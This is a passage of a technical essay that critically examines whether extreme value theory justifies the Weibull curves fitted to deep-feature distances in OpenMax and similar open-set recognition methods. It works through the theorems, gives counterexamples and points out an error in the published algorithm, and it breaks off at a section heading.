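# Whether extreme value theory justifies Weibull fits to distances in deep feature spaces

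## How a Weibull curve is used to reject unknown inputs

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into the classes present in training, called known classes, while rejecting inputs from any other class, called unknown classes. For example, a system that reads handwritten digits should label a 7 as a 7 and reject a letter. Several methods for rejecting unknown inputs use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. They measure how far an input lies from known data inside a neural network, fit a curve called the Weibull distribution to the most extreme distances in the training data, and treat the height of this curve at a new input's distance as the probability that the input is unknown.

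An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes. Its last layer outputs one number per class, and the softmax function converts these numbers v₁, …, v_N into probabilities P(j) = exp(v_j) / Σ exp(v_i), which sum to 1 over the known classes. A digit classifier that receives a letter will therefore label it as one of the ten digits, as *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) points out. Rejecting inputs whose largest softmax probability is low helps somewhat, but softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs. Outputs of 2, −3 and −3 give the first class a probability of 98.7%, and so do outputs of 12, 7 and 7, although the outputs in the first case are much lower. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) also cites "fooling" images, which no person would recognise as any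 object but which a network classifies with near certainty. The paper's own method, OpenMax, instead uses distance to detect unknown inputs, and it is the usual reference point for the Weibull approach.

### Terms

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer of a network outputs for one input. OpenMax uses the layer just before softmax, which has one output per class, so the vector has 1,000 entries for the version of the ImageNet photograph collection that Bendale and Boult used. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, each input becomes a point in a space, the deep feature space, and we can measure the distance between any two inputs. Euclidean distance is straight-line length. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. Bendale and Boult use a weighted combination of the two. They report in their supplement that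 either distance alone did marginally worse, and that cosine distance has a drawback, since two points in the same direction from the origin count as close even when they are far apart.

The distribution function of a random quantity gives the probability that a draw is at most d, and it rises from 0 to 1 as d grows. The tail is the far end of the distribution, in practice the few most extreme values in a sample. The tail size is the number of those values a method uses for its fit.

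The false rejection rate is the share of inputs from known classes that a method rejects as unknown. A method's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the event happens, so 90% of the inputs given a 0.9 probability of being unknown come from unknown classes. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random unknown input gets a higher score than a random known one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a method can separate known from unknown inputs very well even if its probabilities are wrong throughout. For example, squaring every probability leaves AUROC unchanged but turns a calibrated 0.9 into 0.81.

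### OpenMax: the fit

OpenMax adds a calibration stage to a trained network without retraining it. Bendale and Boult applied it to AlexNet, an image network trained on ImageNet. The calibration uses only the training images that the network classifies correctly. For each class, it averages the activation vectors of those images and computes each vector's distance from that mean. In an example from the notes to Bendale and Boult's released code, the network correctly classifies 1,224 of the 1,300 training images in one ImageNet class, so that class has 1,224 distances.

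The 20 largest, about 1.6% of the total, go to a function called FitHigh in *LibMR, the MetaRecognition library*, and the other 1,204 play no part in the fit. (Bendale and Boult settled on 20 by performance on held-out data.) FitHigh returns a Weibull curve with three parameters, a shift τ, a scale λ and a shape κ:

w(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ) for d above τ, and 0 below it.

The Weibull curve w(d) is a distribution function, so it rises with the distance d. It reaches 1 − 1/e, about 63%, at d = τ + λ for any shape κ, and a larger κ makes it climb more steeply around that point. Bendale and Boult interpret w(d), the Weibull score, as the estimated probability that the input is an outlier with respect to the class. They feed each image to the network as ten separate crops and fit a separate mean and curve to each crop for each class, so the full ImageNet system, with 1,000 classes, contains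 10,000 fitted curves.

Bendale and Boult considered a single cut-off on the distance, which would be simpler, but rejected it because activation vectors vary too much between classes for one cut-off to suit them all. Fitting a separate curve for each class puts the distances on a common scale from 0 to 1. This is a good practical reason to rescale distances class by class, but it applies to almost any sensible rescaling. The case for a Weibull curve in particular has to come from extreme value theory.

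### OpenMax: the revised probabilities

When a new input arrives, OpenMax sorts the classes by activation and revises the top α of them, with α = 10 on ImageNet. For the class at rank i it computes the distance from the input to that class's mean, looks up the Weibull score w_i on that class's curve, and multiplies the activation v_i by

ω_i = 1 − w_i · (α + 1 − i)/α.

With α = 10, the rank factor falls from 1.0 for the highest activation to 0.1 for the tenth, because Bendale and Boult expect distance to give a meaningful probability only for the few top-ranked classes. Classes below rank α keep their activations. The activation removed from the top α classes becomes the activation of a new "unknown" class, Σ v_i(1 − ω_i), so the total stays the same. Softmax then runs over the N known classes and "unknown". The system rejects the input if "unknown" has the largest probability, or if the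 largest probability falls below a threshold ε. The second condition covers unknown inputs that lie fairly near a class mean but activate every class weakly.

Suppose a network has four known classes, α is 2, and an input has activations of 10, 6, 2 and 1 for classes A to D. Softmax alone gives class A a probability of 98%. If the input lies far from A's mean compared with A's training images, it might have a Weibull score of 0.9 for A, and suppose its score for B is 0.8. A's activation then falls from 10 to 1 and B's from 6 to 3.6. The 11.4 removed becomes the activation for "unknown", which gets more than 99.9% of the probability. If A's training images were more widely scattered, the same distance might give a score of only 0.05 for A. A would then keep an activation of 9.5, "unknown" would get 2.9, and A's probability would be 99.5%.

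The final OpenMax probability therefore differs from the Weibull score. In the first case, a score of 0.9 became a probability near 1 because softmax exponentiates the activations, so the result depends on their size.

### An error in the printed algorithm

Anyone who programs OpenMax directly from the paper gets something else. Apart from a slip in how it writes the distance, line 3 of the printed Algorithm 2 amounts to

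ω_i = 1 − exp(−((d_i − τ_i)/λ_i)^κ_i) · (α − i)/α.

The exponential on its own is 1 − w, which starts at 1 for the closest inputs and shrinks towards 0 for distant ones. Bendale and Boult's text describes the same line as using the "Weibull CDF probability" (CDF stands for cumulative distribution function), and that quantity runs the opposite way. Under the printed line the inputs nearest to a class mean lose the most activation and the farthest lose almost none. In the invented case the two rules give these activations:

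| | Before revision | Working rule, A's score 0.9 | Working rule, A's score 0.05 | Printed rule, A's score 0.9 | Printed rule, A's score 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 10 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5.25 |
| Class B | 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 6 | 6 |
| Class C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Class D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown | none | 11.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 4.75 |
| Result | A | unknown | A | A | B |

The printed rule accepts the outlier as A and assigns the typical member of A to class B. In a related inconsistency, the proof in the same paper uses ω for a quantity that rises with distance, while the revision step requires one that falls.

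*OpenNet* (Hassen and Chan, 2020), the code for their paper on open-set recognition, calls the libMR library and computes ω with w itself and the rank factor (α + 1 − i)/α. This is the rule given in the previous subsection, and it matches Bendale and Boult's description in words. The rank factor in their printed formula runs from 0.9 down to 0 and so leaves the tenth class unchanged, but this difference matters much less than the reversed sign. Sfeila (2024), in *MeROS*, a Python package for open-set recognition, also notes "apparent inconsistencies/errors/typos" in Bendale and Boult's paper. Sfeila uses a new rule instead, which also penalises inputs unusually close to the mean.

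"OpenMax" can therefore refer to several different methods in published comparisons. Hassen and Chan's code sets the activations of all classes below rank α to 0, whereas the paper leaves them unchanged. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch*, from the pytorch-ood library of detection methods, fits 25 distances by default and uses the "unknown" activation itself as the outlier score, without applying softmax. Bisgin and colleagues use only cosine distance, multiply it by a constant, and take their vectors from one layer earlier in the network. A result for one version may not hold for the others, especially if it concerns the shape of the distance distribution, because the versions compute different distances.

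### What the Weibull curve is supposed to add

Bendale and Boult prove one theorem about OpenMax, that it limits "open space risk", the risk of assigning known labels to inputs far from any training data. The proof needs the score to rise steadily with distance, and any other curve that climbs to 1 as the distance grows would work as well as the Weibull. The theorem does not guarantee that OpenMax rejects unknown inputs close to a known class. In one of Bendale and Boult's own examples, OpenMax labelled a photograph of a subway train, an unknown class, as a streetcar with probability 0.64, higher than the 0.52 from plain softmax. In another, it rejected a gyromitra, a mushroom from a known class, which softmax had labelled correctly with probability 0.9991.

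The justification for using a Weibull curve, and for reading its height as a probability, has to come from extreme value theory. OpenMax is one of three common constructions that appeal to this theory. The second is the Extreme Value Machine, which Rudd and colleagues introduced in 2017. It fits Weibull curves to the smallest distances between a training point and points of other classes. The third is a group of methods that use nearest-neighbour distances, meaning how far an input lies from the closest known example.

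1. The 20 fitted distances are extremes in the statistician's sense, the largest values among many independent draws from a single distribution.
2. A limit theorem covers them. Such theorems state that, under certain conditions, the extremes of a large sample approach one of a few families of curves, whatever distribution the sample came from.
3. The family that applies here is the Weibull, and 20 values are enough to estimate its parameters.
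4. A new input's distance is comparable with the training distances, so the height of the curve at that distance is the probability that the input is unknown.

Bendale and Boult justify the Weibull form mostly by citing earlier work on meta-recognition, which means predicting from a recognition system's output whether the system has made a mistake. That work applied extreme value theory to the system's final scores and found that they followed Weibull distributions. OpenMax instead fits Weibull distributions to distances between activation vectors. These distances have their own distribution and their own dependence between values, so the earlier finding does not establish that a Weibull distribution fits them too.

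The last inference, that a distant input is probably unknown, requires more than the curve provides. OpenMax fits the curve only to known classes, so at best it describes how far members of a class lie from the class mean. The probability that a distant input is unknown also depends on how common unknown inputs are and where they fall in the feature space, and the training images don't contain that information. Bendale and Boult concede part of this when they explain why they did not simply reject inputs above a fixed Weibull score. They write that such a threshold is hard to calibrate "because it depends on the unknown unknowns".

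## What the extreme value theorems state and require

Extreme value theory rests on two limit theorems, one for the largest value in a sample and one for the values above a high threshold. Papers on open-set recognition often cite the first to justify a Weibull fit, but the 20 largest distances that OpenMax uses fall under the second. Both theorems also have conditions that some of these papers omit.

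### The theorem on the largest value

Let M_n be the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution (i.i.d. draws), and let F be the distribution function. M_n is at most x exactly when all n draws are at most x, so P(M_n ≤ x) = F(x)^n.

The formula F(x)^n for the distribution of the maximum of n independent draws from F is exact, but we rarely know F. Letting n grow does not solve this by itself, because F(x)^n goes to 0 at every x below the upper endpoint, which is the top of the range that draws can reach (infinity if there is no top). The maximum moves up towards that endpoint. To get a useful limiting distribution, we have to shift and rescale the maximum as n grows, as we do with averages in the central limit theorem.

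The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is about the result of this rescaling. Suppose there are constants a_n > 0 and b_n such that

P((M_n − b_n)/a_n ≤ z) → G(z) as n → ∞,

and suppose G is non-degenerate, meaning that it does not put all its probability on one point. Then G belongs to the generalized extreme value (GEV) family:

G(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)), wherever the term in square brackets is positive.

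Here μ sets the location, σ > 0 sets the scale, and ξ, the extreme value index, determines the type of tail. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(z − μ)/σ)).

*The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (Sagar et al., 2024), a survey for communications engineers, traces the theorem to Leonard Tippett's work for the British cotton industry, where he noticed that a thread's weakest fibres determine its strength. According to *Tauberian Korevaar* (2022), a mathematical paper on limit theorems, Tippett and Ronald Fisher published the possible limits in 1928 with only sketches of proofs. Boris Gnedenko published a fuller treatment in 1943.

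Few limiting distributions are possible because the largest of 2n draws is also the larger of two maxima, each from n draws. If the distribution of the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to G as n grows, then the larger of two independent draws from G must also have distribution G, up to a shift and a rescaling. The same holds for the largest of any number of draws. For example, if G(z) = exp(−exp(−z)), taking the larger of two draws shifts the distribution right by log 2. The GEV family contains every non-degenerate distribution with this property.

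The sign of ξ divides the family into three types:

- **Reversed Weibull (ξ < 0).** The limit has a finite upper endpoint, at μ − σ/ξ.
- **Gumbel (ξ = 0).** The limit has no upper endpoint, and the chance of passing z falls exponentially.
- **Fréchet (ξ > 0).** The limit has no upper endpoint, and the chance of passing z falls only as a power of z, roughly z^(−1/ξ), so very large values turn up fairly often.

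### Three worked examples

Simple distributions give one example of each type, and all three calculations use the fact that (1 + c/n)^n approaches e^c.

For uniform draws between 0 and 1, F(x) = x. With b_n = 1 and a_n = 1/n, the chance that n(M_n − 1) is at most z, for z below 0, is (1 + z/n)^n, which approaches e^z. The limit is a reversed Weibull distribution with ξ = −1.

For exponential draws, F(x) = 1 − e^(−x). Let M_n be the largest of n draws. With b_n = log n and a_n = 1, the probability that M_n − log n is at most z is (1 − e^(−z)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−e^(−z)), the Gumbel distribution, as n grows.

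For Pareto draws, F(x) = 1 − x^(−α) for x ≥ 1. With b_n = 0 and a_n = n^(1/α), the probability that M_n/a_n ≤ z is (1 − z^(−α)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−z^(−α)) as n grows. This limit is a Fréchet distribution with ξ = 1/α.

The maxima behave very differently as the sample grows:

| | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of limit | Reversed Weibull | Gumbel | Fréchet |
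| Extreme value index ξ | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Median maximum of 1,000 draws | 0.9993 | 7.3 | 38 |
| Median maximum of 1,000,000 draws | 0.9999993 | 14.2 | 1,201 |

A limit distribution's domain of attraction is the set of distributions whose maxima lead to it. A table in *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (2024), an economics paper, lists the normal, gamma, log-normal, logistic and exponential distributions in the Gumbel domain, and the beta and uniform distributions in the reversed Weibull domain. It also lists the ordinary Weibull distribution in the Gumbel domain.

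Gnedenko worked out exactly which distributions belong to the reversed Weibull domain. F must have a finite upper endpoint, and the chance of a draw within s of this endpoint must shrink like a power of s. More precisely, for every c > 0,

P(within c·s of the endpoint) / P(within s of the endpoint) → c^α as s → 0,

with α = −1/ξ. For uniform draws the ratio is exactly c, so α = 1. The condition therefore has two parts, and the second part, about how fast the probability thins out near the endpoint, is the one that the argument for Weibull fits tends to miss.

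### Values above a threshold

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem covers exceedances, the amounts by which values pass a high threshold u. If F satisfies the conditions of the theorem on maxima, then as u rises to the upper endpoint, the exceedance y = X − u of a draw X above u approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

H(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ), with s = σ + ξ(u − μ).

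At ξ = 0 this becomes the exponential curve 1 − exp(−y/s). The index ξ is the same as in the GEV limit for maxima from the same distribution.

The link follows from a short calculation. When n is large, F(x)^n is close to exp(−n(1 − F(x))) in the upper tail. If F(x)^n is also close to a GEV curve, then n(1 − F(x)) is close to [1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ). The probability that a draw exceeds u + y, given that it exceeds u, is (1 − F(u + y))/(1 − F(u)). The factor n cancels, and dividing one bracket by the other gives approximately (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ), which is 1 − H(y).

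In the three worked examples, the GPD describes the excesses over the threshold exactly, at every threshold u within the range of the draws. Uniform draws above u are uniform between u and 1, which gives ξ = −1. Exponential draws above u exceed it by an exponentially distributed amount, which gives ξ = 0. Pareto draws above u exceed it by more than y with probability (1 + y/u)^(−α), which gives ξ = 1/α.

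### Which theorem covers the 20 largest distances

Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, point out that the two theorems call for different data. To fit a GEV curve, we need many maxima, each from a block of the same size. To fit a GPD, we need all the values above a high threshold in one sample. They object that the Extreme Value Machine relies on the theorem on maxima but fits its curve to the k most extreme values of a single sample, a procedure that should rely on the theorem about exceedances.

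The same objection applies to OpenMax. The 1,224 distances for the ImageNet class in the earlier example have only one maximum. We could get more maxima by splitting the distances at random into 24 blocks of 51 and taking the largest from each, and the theorem on maxima would then suggest a GEV curve for these 24 values. Bendale and Boult instead take the 20 largest distances overall. With a random split, about ten of the 24 blocks would contain none of these 20 distances, and several would contain two or more.

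Block maxima and values above a threshold also have differently shaped distributions, so a curve that fits one will generally not fit the other. For exponential draws, the maxima of blocks of size n cluster around log n, with few values far to either side, while the values above a threshold are most common just above it and become steadily rarer.

Another limit theorem gives the joint distribution of the k largest values, with k fixed as n grows. This distribution uses the GEV parameters, but the k values are not independent draws from a GEV distribution, so the theorem does not support fitting a GEV to them as if they were.

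### Weibull and reversed Weibull

Two distributions share the name Weibull, and papers on open-set recognition sometimes switch between them without saying so. The reversed Weibull is a limiting distribution for maxima and has a finite upper endpoint. The ordinary Weibull is a limiting distribution for minima and has a finite lower endpoint but no upper bound.

Any theorem about maxima gives a theorem about minima, because the smallest of a set of numbers is minus the largest of their negatives. If the rescaled maximum of the negated values has the limit exp(−(−z)^κ) for z below 0, then the rescaled minimum of the original values has the limit 1 − exp(−t^κ) for t above 0. This is the ordinary Weibull distribution with shape κ = −1/ξ, where ξ is the index of the negated values. A shape of 2, for example, corresponds to an index of −1/2. The shape κ is always positive, so a positive fitted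 κ is no evidence about the sign of ξ.

One distribution can have different limits at its two ends, so we have to specify the end to know which limit applies. Sagar and colleagues give the example of the exponential distribution, whose maxima have a Gumbel limit and whose minima have an ordinary Weibull limit with κ = 1.

The distinction between maxima and minima matters for OpenMax because it fits the largest distances. A reversed Weibull curve for these distances would reach 1 at some finite distance. The ordinary Weibull curve that OpenMax uses starts at a lower endpoint τ and approaches 1 without reaching it. The ordinary Weibull distribution is in the Gumbel domain of attraction for maxima, so fitting it to large distances amounts to assuming an extreme value index of zero and no upper bound.

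### The inference from "bounded" to "Weibull"

A quantity with a finite upper bound does not necessarily have a reversed Weibull limit, but many summaries of the theorem on maxima can give that impression by describing the three types as exponential tails, heavy tails and bounded tails. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025), for example, pairs "bounded tail" with ξ < 0 and the Weibull distribution. (It also prints ξ = 1 for the Gumbel type, where the value should be 0.)

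Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) use this inference in a proof in *The Extreme Value Machine*. They define margin distances as half the distances from a training point to points of other classes. They negate these distances so that the theorem on maxima applies, observe that the negated distances are bounded above by 0, and conclude that the limit is a reversed Weibull, "as it is the EVT distribution that is bounded from above". They then reverse the sign again to get an ordinary Weibull for the smallest distances. Both sign changes are correct, but the conclusion between them does not follow, because a bound on the draws does not imply a bound on the limit.

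A counterexample shows why this is a mistake. Let

F(x) = 1 − exp(−x/(1 − x)) for x from 0 up to 1.

The draws never reach 1, and F is smooth and strictly increasing. Its maxima still have a Gumbel limit, which we can prove from the exponential example. If E is an exponential draw, then X = E/(1 + E) has the distribution F, because X is at most x exactly when E is at most x/(1 − x). A larger E always gives a larger X, so the largest X comes from the largest E. The largest of n exponential draws is log n + Z, where Z approaches a Gumbel distribution. Writing L = 1 + log n, we get

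M_n = 1 − 1/(L + Z).

Now choose b_n = 1 − 1/L and a_n = 1/L². Then

(M_n − b_n)/a_n = Z/(1 + Z/L).

As n grows, L grows without bound, so Z/L goes to 0 and the right-hand side approaches Z. The limit is therefore Gumbel, with ξ = 0 and no upper endpoint, even though every draw is below 1.

The limit distribution has no finite endpoint because of the rescaling. The original endpoint lies 1/L above b_n, and one unit on the rescaled axis is 1/L², so the endpoint is L units from b_n. That distance is about 8 units for 1,000 draws and about 15 for a million, and it goes to infinity as the sample grows. With uniform draws, the average gap between the maximum and the endpoint stays at about one rescaled unit however large the sample is, so the limit distribution keeps a finite endpoint.

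For a reversed Weibull limit, Gnedenko's condition requires that halving the distance to the endpoint divide the probability of a draw within that distance by a roughly constant factor. F fails this condition because its probability falls too quickly near its endpoint, 1. The chance of a draw within 0.2 of the endpoint is 1.8%, within 0.1 it is 0.012%, and within 0.05 it is about 6 in a billion.

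Statisticians have studied distributions like this F for practical reasons. Fraga Alves and Neves (2013), in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*, write that "a finite endpoint is also possible in the Gumbel domain" and give several examples. One is the negative Fréchet distribution, which gives exactly the F above if we set its endpoint and its parameter β to 1 and keep only the values above 0. Their motivation comes partly from athletics. Human performance in an event presumably has some limit, but an earlier analysis of the best marks left several of these limits blank because its estimates of ξ were close to zero. Fraga Alves and Neves developed an estimator of the endpoint for such cases.

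The reversed Weibull domain contains only distributions with a finite upper endpoint, but not all of them. *How fast extinction occurs in bisexual populations with size-depending mating dynamics?* (2025), a paper in probability theory, states the finite-endpoint requirement in its standard form, citing a 1997 textbook by Embrechts and colleagues.

We can mirror the counterexample to show a gap in the proof by Rudd and colleagues. Suppose the chance of a margin distance of at most s is exp(1 − 1/s) for s between 0 and 1. The distances are then continuous and bounded below by 0, but their minima have a mirrored Gumbel limit rather than a Weibull one. Rudd and colleagues describe the Weibull form as "statistically guaranteed" under "minor assumptions of continuity and smoothness", and this distribution satisfies both assumptions. They could close the gap by assuming that the chance of a distance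 below s shrinks like a power of s as s approaches 0. Whether this is reasonable depends on how the other classes are spread around the training point, which we cannot infer from a lower bound of zero.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices*, make the same inference for the largest distances. They adapt OpenMax to recognise radio transmitters by small differences in their signals. They list the Gumbel, Fréchet and reversed Weibull types, write that "Weibull works for bounded", and add that distances in most recognition systems are bounded on both sides. They also cite earlier work that found Weibull distributions in open-set data. They fit an ordinary Weibull curve to the 20 largest distances for each device, as OpenMax does for each class.

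Even if the distances did have a reversed Weibull limit, this argument would have another problem. Wang and colleagues claim that distances are bounded above, but they fit the ordinary Weibull distribution, which has no upper endpoint.

The assumption that the distances are bounded is probably fine, because pixels have a fixed range and a fixed network with continuous layers turns a bounded set of images into a bounded set of activation vectors. But almost any measurement stored on a computer is bounded, so we can't infer much about the shape of the tail from this. We need to know how quickly the training distances thin out as they approach their largest possible value.

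### What the theorems leave open

The theorem on maxima restricts what the limit can be if the rescaled maxima converge, but it does not guarantee that they converge. *Minimization I.I.D. Prophet Inequality via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) compares it with the central limit theorem, which guarantees that rescaled averages of i.i.d. draws approach a normal distribution if the variance is finite.

Some familiar distributions have no such limit, and *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* lists the binomial, Poisson and geometric among them. If scores on a ten-question test follow a binomial distribution, someone in a large enough group will almost certainly score ten. The maximum therefore settles on ten, and no rescaling gives a non-degenerate limit. The binomial distribution is bounded, so a bounded quantity need not have any of the three limits.

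Continuous distributions can also lie outside every domain of attraction. Suppose the chance of a draw within s of an upper endpoint at 1 is s·(1 + 0.1·sin(log s)), for s between 0 and 1. This is a uniform distribution with a slight ripple, and its distribution function is strictly increasing. The ripple repeats on smaller and smaller scales as s approaches 0, so the ratio in Gnedenko's condition does not converge, which rules out a Weibull limit. The probability near the endpoint shrinks too slowly for a Gumbel limit, and a Fréchet limit requires an infinite endpoint.

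Several papers on open-set recognition leave out this condition and so claim more than the theorems support. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (Jang and Kim, 2020) describes extreme value theory as a theorem that the tails of "any score distribution must always follow an EVT distribution". Rudd and colleagues make nearly the same claim in their review of earlier work.

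These exceptions may be rare in practice, since most standard continuous distributions do have a limit. *Multiunit I.I.D. Prophet Inequalities via Extreme Value Asymptotics* (2026) cites a result that distributions with an extreme value limit are dense among all distributions on the number line, which means that we can approximate any distribution as closely as we like by one that has a limit. But distributions that are very close to each other can have different limits. If we replace the top billionth of any distribution's probability with a uniform, exponential or Pareto tail, the distribution changes by at most a billionth at any point, but its extreme value index becomes negative, zero or positive, respectively. We could not tell these versions apart from a sample of 1,224 distances.

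In practice, it is often reasonable to assume that some limit exists, but assuming a particular type needs further argument. If we assume only that a limit exists, the theorems suggest fitting a GPD with ξ left free, so that the data can favour any of the three types. Fitting only a Weibull curve partly fixes the type in advance.

The theorems also don't specify how large a sample we need. They describe limits as n goes to infinity or as the threshold rises to the endpoint, but a real class has a fixed number of training images. Vignotto and Engelke prove that their estimate of ξ converges to the right value, assuming that the tail size k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. This assumption rules out using a fixed share of the data, or the same 20 values at every sample size, but it doesn't determine the right k for 1,224 distances.

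The theorems also require i.i.d. draws. Sagar and colleagues note that if the draws are independent but have different distributions, the limit may not be one of the three types. Dependent draws require different theorems.

The theorems also don't give a rate of convergence. Sagar and colleagues explain that the rate depends on the original distribution, and that convergence is faster when its tail is already close to a GPD. By 1928, Fisher and Tippett had found that the maxima of normal draws approach the Gumbel limit so slowly that a different approximation is better for numerical work.

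## The largest distances to a class mean

Above a high enough threshold, the distances to a class mean should approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution with some index ξ. The theorem does not determine ξ, which depends on how a class's activation vectors spread around their mean. OpenMax's Weibull curve implies ξ = 0, so we need to know which features give that value, and whether OpenMax's fitting procedure would produce the right curve even for them.

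### How the spread of the features sets the tail

Let R be the Euclidean distance from an activation vector with p entries to its class mean, which we treat as a fixed point for now.

Suppose each entry varies around its mean as an independent normal variable with standard deviation 1. The density of R at r is then proportional to r^(p−1) · exp(−r²/2). Take a threshold u and a point just above it, u + t/u. Dividing the density at that point by the density at u gives

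(1 + t/u²)^(p−1) · exp(−t − t²/(2u²)).

As u grows with p fixed, this ratio approaches exp(−t), so the distribution of the exceedances approaches an exponential, with ξ = 0 and a typical size of 1/u. If the entries are correlated or have different variances, the direction with the largest variance dominates at large u, and the limit is still exponential.

Heavy-tailed features instead give a GPD with positive ξ. Suppose the entries are independent and the chance that entry i deviates by more than r falls like c_i · r^(−α). A very large distance then almost always comes from one very large entry, so P(R > r) is close to (c_1 + … + c_p) · r^(−α). For large u, the chance that R exceeds u + y, given that it exceeds u, is about (1 + y/u)^(−α), which is the survival function of a GPD with ξ = 1/α. If the entries have different exponents, the smallest one determines the tail, so a single heavy-tailed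 output among 1,000 is enough to make ξ positive.

With α = 4, about 6% of the distances beyond any high threshold are more than twice the threshold. If the distance instead comes mostly from one direction in which the features are normally distributed, and 20 of 1,224 images exceed the threshold, the share is about 0.01%.

For bounded features, ξ depends on how much probability lies near the farthest possible point:

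- If the vectors are uniform in a ball around the mean, the chance of a distance within a small gap g of the radius is proportional to g, so ξ = −1.
- If they are uniform in a cube, only the corners are at the maximum distance. The chance of landing within g of that maximum is proportional to g^p, so ξ = −1/p.
- For cosine distance, the maximum of 2 is at the point opposite the class mean. If the directions have a positive, continuous density there, the chance of landing within g of 2 is proportional to g^((p−1)/2), so ξ = −2/(p−1).

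With 1,000 outputs, the last two values are −0.001 and −0.002, which are too close to zero to distinguish from it with any realistic sample. The counterexample in the previous section, a bounded quantity with a Gumbel limit, had ξ = 0 exactly. So if we know only that the features are bounded, ξ could be nearly anywhere from −1 to 0, and values below −1 are possible too.

The cosine term in OpenMax's combined distance is at most 2, so adding it to the Euclidean distance cannot remove a power-law tail or create a finite endpoint.

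### The tail at OpenMax's threshold

These are limits, and the tail above a threshold that 20 of 1,224 distances exceed may be far from them. We can measure how far by using the GPD, for which the probability of exceeding y, divided by the density at y, equals s + ξy, a line with slope ξ. For any other smooth distribution, the slope of this ratio at a threshold gives a local index, the value of ξ that the tail appears to have there.

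If features are normal with 1,000 entries and unit variances, the distance R is close to normal, with a mean of about 31.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. OpenMax's threshold lies 2.14 standard deviations above the mean, where the local index is −0.14. If one direction dominates the distance instead, the local index is −0.12. Even at a threshold that only one image in a million exceeds, the local index for a normal distance is still −0.04. Distances from normal features would therefore look slightly as if they had a finite endpoint, although their limiting distribution has none. Fisher and Tippett noticed this slow convergence in 1928.

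A more serious problem arises if the farthest images are of a different kind. Bendale and Boult observed that many samples far from the training data show several objects. In one of their examples, a photograph labelled "agama", a kind of lizard, also contains a jeep. OpenMax rejected the agama label for the whole picture and gave its highest probability, 0.26, to "jeep". When they cropped the photograph to each object, OpenMax accepted each crop as the right class.

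Suppose that 20 of a class's 1,224 images are unusual in this way and all lie farther from the class mean than the ordinary images. The 20 largest distances then cover the whole group of unusual images, not just its upper tail, so their distribution could have almost any shape. The exceedance theorem would begin to apply only at a threshold far out among the unusual images, and we would need a much larger sample to reach it. A humped Weibull curve might fit these 20 distances quite well, but extreme value theory would not explain why.

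Only measurement can show which of these cases holds for a given network. Neither Bendale and Boult nor Wang and colleagues estimated ξ for their distances. Wang and colleagues plotted a histogram of all the distances for one radio transmitter before fitting the 20 largest, but a histogram of a whole class mostly shows the bulk of the distribution.

Wang and colleagues also compared several distances, using a Weibull fit with each. With three of the six transmitters unknown, the system recognised 44% of the signals from unknown transmitters using cosine distance, 89% using Euclidean distance and 93% using the two combined. The choice of distance therefore mattered a great deal in their system, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curve, because changing the distance also changes how far apart known and unknown inputs lie. A curve that suits the tail of one distance may not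 suit another.

### Why a Weibull curve does not match the exceedance theorem

Suppose the tail does have ξ = 0, which is the most favourable case for OpenMax. An ordinary Weibull curve fitted to the exceedances still has to have the right shape. If the curve starts at the threshold, its density at an exceedance y is

(κ/λ) · (y/λ)^(κ−1) · exp(−(y/λ)^κ).

As y approaches 0, the Weibull density goes to infinity if κ is below 1 and to zero if κ is above 1. The GPD density at y = 0 is 1/s, which is finite and positive. A Weibull curve that starts at the threshold is therefore a GPD only if κ = 1, when it becomes the exponential curve 1 − exp(−y/λ), the GPD with ξ = 0.

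The free shape parameter κ lets the Weibull curve imitate other tails to some extent, since a κ below 1 gives a tail heavier than the exponential and a κ above 1 gives a lighter one. But no value of κ produces a power-law tail or a finite endpoint. A κ above 1 also implies that distances just above the threshold are rare, and there is no reason for this to be true, because the threshold is only where the analyst chose to cut the sample.

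The same problem arises in choosing the tail size. If a GPD describes the exceedances over one threshold, a GPD with the same ξ describes the exceedances over every higher threshold. Weibull curves lack this property unless κ = 1. If the exceedances over the 21st largest distance followed a Weibull curve with κ = 2, the exceedances over the 11th largest could not follow any Weibull curve that starts at the new threshold. Bendale and Boult tried several tail sizes and chose among them by performance. If each curve starts at its own threshold, at most one of those fits could have been exactly right, unless the tail was exponential.

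There is a sound way to use an ordinary Weibull distribution for large distances, which is to assume that it describes the upper part of the whole distribution and to fit it conditionally on being above the threshold. The chance of exceeding the threshold u by more than y is then

exp(−((u + y)/λ)^κ + (u/λ)^κ).

For example, the distance from the mean of a two-dimensional normal distribution with equal variances exactly follows a Weibull distribution with κ = 2. As u rises, the conditional curve approaches the exponential, consistent with the exceedance theorem. OpenMax's formula omits the second term, so it treats the 20 largest distances as a complete sample from a Weibull distribution.

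### The portfolio argument

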